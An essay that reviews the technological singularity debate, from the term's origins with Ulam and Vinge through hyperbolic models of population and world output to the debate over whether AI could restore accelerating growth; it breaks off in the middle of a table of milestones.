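# The technological singularity: the argument from historical trends, the claim that existing knowledge and values would lapse, and the critics

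## What proponents mean by the technological singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothesised break in history, when technical progress has sped up so much that human affairs can no longer continue as we know them. Most writers who take the idea seriously expect greater-than-human intelligence to cause the break, either in machines or in technologically enhanced people. Mathematicians discussed the idea in the 1950s, a science-fiction writer gave it its present name in the 1980s, and computer scientists, economists and philosophers have argued over it since. Its proponents reason from long historical trends, and some conclude that present knowledge, institutions and values would cease to apply.

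The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Ulam's (1958) obituary *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Von Neumann was a Hungarian-born mathematician who created the theory of games and did early work on computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live, which made it look as though humanity was nearing an "essential singularity", a point after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

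The remark, one sentence long, is that technology and ways of life are changing faster and faster, that this looks like the approach to a break, and that the familiar form of human affairs ends there. The claim about the break is hedged ("the appearance of approaching"), and "as we know them" leaves open that human affairs might go on in some other form. Ulam gives no date, growth rate or curve, and he doesn't mention machine intelligence. He also doesn't put the sentence in quotation marks, so the wording is his own, and nobody can now tell whether von Neumann used the word "singularity".

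Just before that passage, Ulam quotes von Neumann directly on a different worry, that civilisation might stop prizing abstract science because "the interests of humanity may change". Changing values were therefore discussed alongside the singularity from the start, though von Neumann did not link this worry to machines or acceleration. Ulam also says that von Neumann forecast events by extending his enormous knowledge of history forward through "a sort of analytic continuation". This is close to trend extrapolation, in which later writers fit a curve to past data and read future values off it. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War and the events that led to it were right. After the war he thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once, but it did not happen.

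### Vinge, Kurzweil and Shanahan

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer at San Diego State University, gave the term its present meaning. He first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the central passage, in which Vinge predicted that we will soon create intelligences greater than our own and that the world will then "pass far beyond our understanding". He gave no more specific date. As part of his evidence, he said that science fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, they needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

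Ten years later, Vinge (1993) gave a fuller statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers might become "awake", large networks might wake up together with their users, the link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved along a steady curve for decades. Vinge based his date mainly on that curve and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years from now. He named years because an acquaintance had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

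Vinge's view also differed from that of von Neumann, who seemed to him to have had "normal progress" in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get a glut of new technology that they never properly absorbed. He allowed that the singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, the computers of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and hardware progress would level off before machines reached superhuman intelligence.

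In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) argues from historical trends and defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributes this to his law of accelerating returns, the thesis that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because each stage's products help to build the next. In his version, humans merge with their machines, and the resulting civilisation "will remain human" even when most of its intelligence is no longer biological. Kurzweil expected supercomputers powerful enough to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, adequate software models of it by the mid-2020s, and, by the end of the 2020s, a computer that passes the Turing test by conversing so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person.

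*The Singularity is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) keeps the dates from his 2005 book, 2045 for the singularity and 2029 for the Turing test. He now describes the singularity as an event instead of a period, and his definition is more concrete. He predicts that people will expand their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, and that by 2045 they will have extended their minds many millions of times over.

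Kurzweil claims von Neumann as a forerunner. He prints Ulam's sentence as von Neumann's own words, leaves out the phrase about changes in the mode of human life, and takes the acceleration to mean exponential growth, which is growth at a constant percentage rate. Ulam reported only that progress was accelerating. Many different curves would fit that description, and the choice among them matters a good deal.

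Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, wrote the introductory book *The Technological Singularity* (2015). The university's announcement, *Professor of Cognitive Robotics, Murray Shanahan has recently published a new book*, gives the broadest of these definitions, under which the singularity arrives if artificially intelligent machines, cognitively enhanced biological intelligence, or both overtake humans. A singularity in this sense would not require acceleration, because machines could overtake humans slowly. Shanahan offers no date. Penguin Random House's catalogue says he aims to study a range of scenarios, and it attributes the mid-century date to "some singularity theorists".

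### Two borrowed images

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function is undefined or stops being well behaved. Kurzweil uses the simple example y = 1/x. When x is 0.1, y is 10; when x is 0.001, y is 1,000. As x shrinks towards zero, y grows without limit, and at zero the function has no value. If x is the time remaining until some future date and y is the rate of change, the example suggests a history with a definite end-point, where the rate of change exceeds any limit and the formula no longer describes anything.

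Exponential growth never becomes infinite at a finite date. A quantity that doubles every year is enormous after a century but still finite, and the same holds for the "double exponential" growth that Kurzweil finds in computing, where the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil acknowledged in 2005 that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that the curve only looks vertical to people with unenhanced minds. He repeated in 2024 that he means the term as a metaphor and that rates of change will never become infinite. A true mathematical singularity at a finite date requires hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises with the quantity itself.

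Ulam's phrase was "essential singularity", which has a technical meaning that later writers seldom mention. The size of the function 1/x grows without bound as x approaches zero from any direction. The function e^(1/x), which has an essential singularity at zero, instead grows without bound as x approaches from the positive side and shrinks to zero as x approaches from the negative side. If x may also be a complex number, the function comes arbitrarily close to any value within even the smallest neighbourhood of zero. Taken literally, then, the phrase would describe a point near which no outcome is excluded, rather than one where some quantity becomes infinite. Nobody knows whether two mathematicians in conversation meant it so strictly.

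The other image comes from astrophysics. General relativity predicts a singularity at the centre of a black hole, where density becomes infinite and the theory breaks down. Around it lies the event horizon, a boundary of finite size from inside which not even light can return, so an outside observer cannot see what happens within. Kurzweil notes that the forces are finite anywhere one could measure them. The horizon thus suggests a point of no return and a limit on what can be seen, without requiring any rate to become infinite. It also depends on the observer's position, and Kurzweil uses this to argue that the break exists for our "currently limited framework" and that people who grow more intelligent along with their technology will be able to follow what happens. Even now he finds it "difficult, although not impossible" to look past the horizon.

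These images support different claims. The mathematical singularity is used to make a claim about a growth curve, which data could count for or against. The event horizon is used to make a claim about observers, that there is a prediction horizon beyond which people today can neither foresee nor understand events. A writer can hold either claim without the other, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from switching between them.

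### Shared elements and rival schools

Definitions of the singularity vary, but Amnon Eden, who co-edited a volume of essays for and against the idea, found common elements. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), written for policy makers, Eden concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century include acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. A discontinuity is a break after which the earlier pattern no longer describes events. Superintelligence is intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. Eden adds that IQ scores would lose their meaning for such minds.

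The formula is useful, but proponents agree less than it suggests. By Eden's own account, authors differ on what is accelerating: intelligence, computations per dollar, or economic growth. The discontinuity may take a few hours or several decades. Von Neumann's remark, to which Eden traces the term, does not mention superintelligence, and Kurzweil's singularity is discontinuous only to people who have not been through it. Eden also holds that the word appears to come from black holes rather than mathematics. That is clearly right for Vinge's 1983 article, since Vinge used the image himself, but it is doubtful for the 1958 obituary, because "essential singularity" is a mathematical term, Ulam mentions analytic continuation on the next page, and physicists had not yet adopted the name "black hole".

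Eden's other distinction, which matters more in practice, is between a singularity of artificial intelligence, in which machines surpass us, and a singularity of enhanced human intelligence, in which our descendants surpass us by merging with their technology. Eden observes that writers usually present the machine scenario as a grave threat and the enhancement scenario as a triumph over disease, ageing and want, so people who use one word for both misunderstand each other. Kurzweil describes the enhancement scenario, while Shanahan's definition covers both. Vinge also covers both, and had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be the safer option, but after working through the proposals he found some of them frightening too. One of his readers had pointed out that enhanced individuals would form "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge thought that a mind built from scratch might be gentler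 than one with a long evolutionary history of deadly competition.

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, grouped views of the singularity into three schools according to their arguments. For each school, he separated a modest core claim from a strong one.

- Accelerating change. The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which one can predict with fair precision when a technology will arrive. Yudkowsky names Kurzweil as an advocate.
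- Event horizon. The core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind from anything in human experience. The strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable: to know where a chess computer will move, you would have to play at its level. The advocate here is Vinge.
- Intelligence explosion. The core claim, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, is that minds able to improve minds close a feedback loop. The strong claim is that the loop runs away, as a nuclear chain reaction does when each fission triggers more than one further fission, and produces superintelligence before it meets any physical limit. Yudkowsky counts himself among the advocates.

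Yudkowsky argues that the strong claims tend to contradict one another, although the core claims support one another. His example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on computer chips, past the arrival of machines smarter than people. This forecast conflicts with the strong event-horizon claim, which holds that nobody can predict what happens after that arrival. It also conflicts with the strong intelligence-explosion claim, which implies that progress would by then run at the speed of transistors and outpace Moore's law. Kurzweil makes a forecast of this kind. He expects computers to match human intelligence in the 2020s, then extends his exponential trend to the end of the century, when he expects nonbiological intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence.

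The schools separate claims more cleanly than people. Vinge, the sole representative of the event horizon school, also took his dates from a hardware trend and described a runaway in which intelligent entities create more intelligent ones on ever shorter time scales. Yudkowsky is himself a partisan of one school. But the contradictions he points to are real, and a reader who meets the word "singularity" has to find out which claim its user is making.

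### The argument in five steps

The versions differ in emphasis, but the case from historical trends to the collapse of present knowledge and values can be laid out in one sequence:

1. Technological progress has accelerated over the course of history.
2. It will go on accelerating.
3. Continued acceleration leads to a break in history, usually by way of superintelligence.
4. After the break, present knowledge no longer applies.
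5. After the break, present values no longer apply.

Each of the five steps can be accepted or rejected separately, and no single author needs all of them. Step 1 is a claim about the past, which historical data can test. Step 2 is a forecast that could fail even if step 1 is true, because growth that looks exponential for a long time may still level off. Step 3 needs more than step 2, since an exponential can continue indefinitely without a break. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity in step 3, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank the next leap in complexity above earlier ones. Someone else might reject step 2 but accept the break, on the ground that a single invention could cause it while progress in general slows down.

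Steps 4 and 5 are also independent of each other. A person may have no idea what the world will look like in fifty years and still think that cruelty will be wrong. Values can also change while the world remains fully intelligible, and the change of interests that von Neumann feared for abstract science would not have required a break.

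## Growth curves, world population and world output

Testing whether progress has accelerated throughout history requires a quantity that researchers can estimate over thousands of years. The usual choices are world population and world output, the total value of the goods and services people produce in a year. Writers who find a singularity in these records think the numbers follow a hyperbolic curve, which, unlike an exponential or logistic curve, rises to infinity at a finite time.

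### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Let N be the size of a population and r its growth rate, the fraction by which it grows in a year. If r stays constant, growth is exponential:

dN/dt = rN, so N(t) = N₀e^(rt)

Here N₀ is the initial size. The doubling time is ln 2/r, or about 35 years at a growth rate of 2 per cent a year, regardless of the population's size.

Logistic growth adds a ceiling, L:

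dN/dt = rN(1 − N/L), so N(t) = L/(1 + e^(−r(t − h)))

where h is the date at which N reaches half of L. While N is small compared with L, the bracket in the first equation is close to 1 and the equation is almost the exponential one. As N approaches L, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops.

Early data therefore cannot separate the two curves. In the table below, each quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles once per period.

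| Period | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 31.9 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 126 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |

A long run of exponential data is no evidence against a ceiling. After five periods, the exponential curve and the curve with the lower ceiling are only 3 per cent apart. With a measurement error of 7 per cent, an observer could not tell them apart until about the seventh period, when the quantity has already grown more than a hundredfold. Nor could the observer use the early figures to locate the ceiling, because the two logistic columns also differ by about 3 per cent in period five, even though one ceiling is ten times the other.

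In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is itself proportional to N. Write it as N/C, where C is a constant:

dN/dt = N²/C

The easiest way to solve this is to follow 1/N instead of N. By the chain rule, d(1/N)/dt = −(1/N²)(dN/dt) = −1/C, so 1/N falls by the same amount every year:

1/N(t) = 1/N₀ − t/C

Because 1/N falls in a straight line, it reaches zero at t* = C/N₀, where N becomes infinite. Rearranging gives N(t) = C/(t* − t). The growth rate is 1/(t* − t), which is 1 per cent a year when a century remains before t* and 10 per cent when ten years remain.

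Suppose that N₀ is 1 billion and C is 40 billion person-years, so that t* is 40 years away. The population reaches 2 billion after 20 years, 4 billion after 30 and 8 billion after 35. Each doubling takes half of the time left before year 40, so the infinite series of doubling times has a finite sum, 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20/(1 − ½) = 40 years.

Doubling times can also shrink without adding up to a finite span. If they run 20, 10, 6.7, 5, 4 years and so on (20 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on), their total grows without limit. The double exponential that Kurzweil finds in computing behaves roughly like this, so it never becomes infinite.

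More generally, the growth rate may be proportional to some power of N, say sN^B. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, it follows the simple hyperbola above. Any B greater than 0 produces a singularity, at t* = 1/(sBN₀^B), because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. Much of the dispute over the historical record is about the size of B and whether a single B can describe all of history.

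### The doomsday equation of 1960

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve of this kind to world population and dated its singularity to Friday, 13 November 2026. They began by disputing the logistic curve. Biologists had found that it described the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, where crowding makes individuals compete for food and lowers the growth rate.

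Von Foerster and colleagues argued that crowding could have the opposite effect on creatures that communicate. Such creatures can form coalitions until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. More members make a more versatile coalition, which blunts environmental hazards and improves living conditions. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population, in proportion to N^(1/k), and solved the resulting equation:

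N = K/τ^k, where τ is the number of years left until the singularity

To fit the curve, von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 published estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, discarding any that seemed merely to repeat another. A least-squares fit gave K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.990 and a singularity at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7 per cent. Since k is almost exactly 1, the curve is very close to a simple hyperbola, and the population should always double in about half the time remaining before the singularity. The 0.87 corresponds to 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday, and the exact day was a joke, given the 5.5-year margin.

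Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and used the equation to show that any population growing at an accelerating rate is heading for trouble. He and his co-authors reasoned that people would not starve, because technology had always kept pace with population, but would be "squeezed to death". They wanted a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would cut the birth rate to about half and the average family to just over two children. They also ran the curve backwards and found that it placed the first human being 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. The formula plainly failed at some point before the period its data covered, and it might also fail after it.

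The next table compares the formula's results with actual population. The population figures for 1960 and 1990 come from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and those for 2000 and 2020 are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

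For three decades the forecast looked accurate, if anything too cautious. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), it was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and population began to fall behind it only in about 1993.

The break appears earlier in the growth rates. The formula implies average growth of 1.6 per cent a year in the 1960s, 1.9 per cent in the 1970s and 2.4 per cent in the 1980s. Kremer's figures for the same decades are 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 per cent. Hyperbolic growth requires a rising rate, but the actual rate was falling from the 1960s onwards. Because population had started out ahead of the curve, it stayed close to the forecast for some twenty years after the rate began to fall, and the forecast still appeared accurate in 1985.

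Growth slowed because people had fewer children. IBTimes UK puts today's global birth rate at slightly less than half that of 1960, close to the cut that von Foerster and colleagues had asked for. For the start of 2026, their formula gave about 205 billion people, some twenty-five times the actual number. In its subtitle, the paper forecast an infinite population only "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". The outcome therefore refutes the extrapolation but does not show whether the curve described the past correctly.

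### Yakovenko's re-analysis

Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, returned to that question in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N against time, so that a hyperbola appears as a straight line falling to zero. Between about 1700 and 2000 the points lie close to such a line, which reaches zero in 2030, very near the date given in 1960.

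The line does not extend further back. Yakovenko finds that population grew exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, multiplying by e (about 2.7) roughly every 2,800 years. It then grew somewhat faster than exponentially until about 1700, when the pace roughly quadrupled. The curve that fits the data before 1700 also has a singularity, but in the year 3130.

Yakovenko's reconstruction undercuts a striking claim in the 1960 paper. Von Foerster and colleagues had calculated that, given the population figures of their day, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Elizabeth I to within 110. In Yakovenko's reconstruction, population growth did not follow the same law in both periods, so a forecaster in 1700 with all the earlier data would have been wrong by about eleven centuries.

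Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. His evidence is that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000, by about 18 parts per million for every additional billion people. This close match does not establish how much of the population growth the fuels caused, since a growing population also burns more fuel. He assumes in his own equations that the influence runs both ways.

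After 2000 the points bend away from the straight line, and Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola with a formula that has no infinity:

N = C/√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Far from 2030, the 32² term hardly matters and the curve is hyperbolic. Near 2030, it keeps the denominator from reaching zero, so the population peaks at 8.23 billion instead of becoming infinite. He suggests that growth is cut off because a population can hardly transform itself much faster than its members live and die. On a hyperbola, the characteristic time of growth shrinks towards zero, but in his formula it never falls below 64 years.

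Yakovenko's prediction of a peak around 2030 is riskier than his description of the past. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. The formula he chose also makes his curve symmetrical around 2030, so population falls as steeply as it rose, to 5.82 billion by 2062. That is an average loss of 75 million people a year. Only about 60 million people a year die at present, so deaths would have to rise even if nobody were born. Yakovenko allows that the peak could come a decade or two late, which would matter little on the scale of human history. Such a delay would not change his main finding for the singularity debate, that population grew hyperbolically for about three centuries and then stopped following that curve.

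### Kremer's model of population and ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues had offered an analogy with coalitions but no economic mechanism. Kremer supplied one in 1993 by combining two old ideas. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows until the food supply limits it. The second is that more people means more inventors.

Let A be the level of technology and p the population, working a fixed amount of land. Output is A·p^α, where α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is then A·p^(α − 1). Kremer assumes that population rises when income per person is above a certain level and falls when it is below, so income always returns to that level and better technology eventually increases the population instead. If α is two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually supports a population about 3 per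 cent larger.

Technology in turn depends on population. Ideas are what economists call nonrival: inventing the plough costs the same whether a hundred people use it or a million. If each person has the same chance, g, of having a useful idea, a population twice as large improves its technology at twice the rate, so the growth rate of A is g·p. Putting the two halves together gives

growth rate of population = [g/(1 − α)] × p

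This is the hyperbolic equation, now with an explanation attached. More people have more ideas, which feed more people.

Kremer tested the model on population estimates running from one million BC to 1990. Across 37 periods, the annual growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. He found the same pattern in three other sets of population estimates. Growth accelerated over very long periods, averaging less than 0.00073 per cent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, 0.037 per cent from then until the year 1, and 0.073 per cent from the year 1 to 1600.

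Kremer also tests the idea using geography. When the ice caps melted at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology. By 1500, the regions' technological ranking matched the order of their land areas. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, and then mainland Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer puts the probability of this ranking arising by chance at 1 in 120.

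That calculation treats land area as the only relevant difference between the regions, although they also differed in climate, plants and animals. The predicted densities also fit less well than the predicted ranking. The model reproduces the Old World's population density only with a feedback about six times as strong as the one in Kremer's regressions, and it then predicts 0.06 people per square kilometre for the Americas, where his source estimates 0.36. The test supports a link between population and invention much better than it supports the exact hyperbolic law.

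Kremer also explains why the trend ended. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so when technology improves fast enough, income per person slowly rises. Beyond some level of income, people begin to have fewer children. Higher output then no longer leads to more people, which breaks the loop, and population growth declines because of prosperity, without famine or ecological collapse. The early model did not predict this decline. Kremer added it by letting fertility fall as income rises, as theory and evidence from actual countries suggested it does. In the forum discussion *Modeling the human trajectory*, one reader called such a breakdown "the natural fate of models of early growth of anything".

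### World output: one curve or several jumps

Once technology began to raise incomes instead of population, population became a poor measure of progress, and later writers turned to world output. Output is population multiplied by output per person, so it can accelerate more sharply than population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) proposes that what each person produced beyond subsistence grew in proportion to population. The total surplus would then grow as the square of population, and the paper finds that world output followed such a "quadratic-hyperbolic" path until 1973.

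The economist Robin Hanson has argued instead that growth changes speed abruptly. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, described an economy with a slow mode, in which people's impatience limits investment, and a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth limits it. He thought historical trends pointed to a switch in about a century and a half. Hanson (2000) treated the history of world output as a sequence of exponential modes, in which output grew at a steady rate under hunting, a much higher steady rate under farming, and a still higher one under industry.

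Extrapolating the jumps between growth modes can still lead to a singularity, even though each mode on its own is exponential and could last for ever. If the doubling time of the economy fell from a thousand years to ten, for example, another jump of the same proportion would reduce it to about five weeks. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, David Roodman, an adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, notes that Hanson expected a doubling time of days or weeks after the next transition and thought very large changes likely within a century. Roodman adds that the revolution after that could follow within days and bring a doubling time of seconds. Waiting times that shrink in this way add up to a finite span, just as 20 + 10 + 5 + … does. However, the extrapolation rests on only two past transitions, which are too few to establish a regularity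 with much confidence.

Roodman's model returns to a single continuous process and adds chance. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the growth rate of output varies with a power of output, the exponent B from earlier, and random shocks occur at every moment. A shock changes the base from which growth continues, so a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. Earlier statistical work, including Kremer's, had not carried shocks forward in this way. The model produces a range of possible histories and futures instead of one curve.

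Roodman estimates B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE, which means that each doubling of output cuts the next doubling time by roughly a third. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next two take 13.7 and 9.3. Output in the model still becomes infinite, but after about 63 years instead of the 40 in the simple hyperbola. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50 per cent chance of world output growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2043, compared with about 3 per cent a year recently.

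Roodman does not take the infinity literally. When he lets the economy use up natural resources, the infinities disappear, and an explosion can turn into an implosion. He concludes that the good fit to the past is stronger evidence that "the human system is unstable" than that growth is destined to rise. This is a weaker claim than that a singularity is coming, but it also counts against the assumption that the steady growth of the last century will continue.

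### Garfinkel's objections

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, questioned the data behind all these curves. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he tested whether the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming to the twentieth century, and found very little support for this. Growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he saw almost no evidence that this continued a long-standing trend. A single transition from slow to fast growth would fit at least as well.

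Most of the early figures are close to guesswork. As far as Garfinkel could establish, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Even for the year 1, the data sets that Kremer prints range from 133 to 300 million people. His main series uses 170 million, which makes annual growth roughly double, from 0.037 per cent before the year 1 to 0.073 per cent afterwards. With 300 million, the rates are 0.043 and 0.037 per cent, so the acceleration disappears.

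Several confirmations of the hyperbola are also less independent than they look, because they rely largely on one set of estimates. Kremer took most of his figures before 1900 from an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The economist Brad DeLong built his world output series on Kremer's population figures. According to Hanson, DeLong filled the gap before modern statistics by using a relation between population growth and income per person that held between about 1850 and 1950. Hanson then used DeLong's series, as did AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background document for the book *What We Owe the Future*, notes that Angus Maddison, the other main source of long-run output figures,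 also drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500.

Claims that growth followed a single curve have the same weakness. *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (2017) plots the reciprocal of Maddison's world output figures and finds a straight line. It concludes that there were never separate regimes of growth, and that output followed one hyperbola until it began to depart from it in the early 1900s. The straight line is strong evidence if the early points are measurements, but if they are largely guesses, it may reflect how historians fill gaps more than how output grew.

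Garfinkel also looked at archaeological evidence, including radiocarbon dates, which researchers use to roughly estimate how a region's population changed over time. He judged the best-grounded data sets to be at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. He also doubted Kremer's mechanism, because the history of agriculture suggested to him that the model overstates the role of innovation in early growth. Overall, he concluded that the pattern of early growth is unknown. He thought the most likely alternative to hyperbolic growth was that pre-industrial growth followed no neat curve but stayed below some rough upper limit.

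Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the same discussion. He provisionally accepted that the population figures between the year 1 and 1500 were too noisy to use, but said that discarding them removes evidence on both sides. The remaining data still show acceleration since 1500, where the data are better, and across the much longer span since prehistory. Three exponentials also have more adjustable parameters than one accelerating process, so they should fit better for that reason alone, but he thought they fitted the period after 1500 terribly. He thought people took the three-stage story seriously mainly because of a folk sense that farming and industry were revolutions, which he considered no better founded than the numbers Garfinkel rejects.

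Roodman objected that Garfinkel had concentrated on whether B equals 1, when any B above 0 leads to a singularity. But he partly conceded the main point. When he fitted his model to output up to 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance of an economy as large as that of 1820. That is a mild surprise by the usual standards of statistics, but it comes at the time one would expect if industrialization had caused a jump in growth. He now finds it plausible that growth speeds up in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that there will be no more of them.

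Both sides agree that growth has been enormously faster in recent centuries than in prehistory, and no plausible correction to the data will change that. But the evidence does not establish a single law of growth from early farming to industrialization, and without such a law there is no well-defined curve to extend into the future. Those who hold the episodic view cannot rule out another jump, nor can they use the historical record to predict when it would come.

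### Could AI restore the feedback?

Proponents respond to the break of the 1960s by suggesting that machines could take over the part population growth once played. *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, describes past acceleration as a loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. It calls the historical data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with this pattern. Falling birth rates cut the link from output to people. If machines could do people's work, including having ideas, an economy could again turn its output into additional workers by building them. Readers of the blog post *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled* made the same suggestion.

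Davidson (2021) developed this into a full argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. He defines explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year, a rate that would double the world economy about every two and a half years. Anyone forecasting such growth has to explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while world output accelerated over the last ten thousand. Davidson's explanation uses a refinement that Kremer had discussed, in which new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If the research population grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually grows at a steady rate of n/(1 − φ), where φ is a number below 1 that measures how much existing knowledge helps to produce new knowledge.

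If φ is one-half, a research population growing at 1 per cent a year yields technical progress of 2 per cent a year, and if that population stops growing, progress eventually stops too. Growth accelerates only if rising output enlarges the population that does the research. This happened when people were poor and had more children as food became plentiful, but it no longer does. On this account, the historical acceleration, the recent steady growth and a future explosion all follow from the same equations, depending on whether rising output can increase the number of workers.

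Christiano described how world output might accelerate smoothly even as a new kind of growth replaced the old one. In his example, an automated part of the economy doubles every one or two years. At first it is too small to notice in world figures. When it reaches a tenth of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds about 10.

In a paper he released again in May 2026, Roodman (2026) frames the dispute as a choice between two ways of forecasting. He grants that a reasonable "inside view", based on what economists know about present conditions, has world growth settling at 2.5 per cent a year or less, since population growth will slow or halt by 2100 and fewer countries will have room to catch up with the richest. His "outside view" is based on the record since 10,000 BCE, in which the growth rate has often changed. The outside view does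 not depend on a theory of AI, but if his model is right that the human system tends towards instability, artificial workers are an obvious candidate for setting it off again.

The reply is coherent, and it meets the objection that the trend simply ended. But it depends on the demanding condition that machines replace human labour across nearly the whole economy, because any essential task that still needed people would hold back the rest, however cheap everything else became. Whether AI research could speed itself up before then is a separate argument. In either case, the forecast no longer rests on extending a curve, which von Foerster and colleagues could do without knowing what anyone would invent next. Anyone who now expects acceleration to resume has to show that a particular technology can do what additional people used to do, and estimates of ancient populations cannot help establish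 this.

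## Timelines of historical milestones

Proponents also argue from lists of major events. A typical list runs from the formation of the galaxy or the origin of life, through the first animals, the first humans, farming, writing and the steam engine, to the computer or the Internet. The gaps between entries shrink from billions of years to decades. Such a list covers far more time than any estimate of population or output, and it seems to show human technology continuing an acceleration that began with life itself, though the compiler has to choose which events to include.

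### Kurzweil's countdown chart

The best-known example is "Countdown to Singularity", a chart that Kurzweil printed in several versions in his 2005 book. Each point is an event, with the horizontal axis showing how long ago it happened and the vertical axis showing how many years passed before the next event on the list. In the main version both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along an axis multiplies the number of years by the same factor. The points fall close to a straight line that runs down towards the present.

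Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, could not trace the events behind this version. Another version, however, uses a list published by Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, who had combined thirteen lists. These included Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", which compresses the history of the universe into one year, timelines from the American Museum of Natural History and the Encyclopaedia Britannica, a list that the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer drew up for Modis, and one of Modis's own. Kurzweil left out the Big Bang and kept the other 27 milestones, some of which appear below.

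| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life on Earth | 4 billion | 2 billion | 50% |
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 57% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% |
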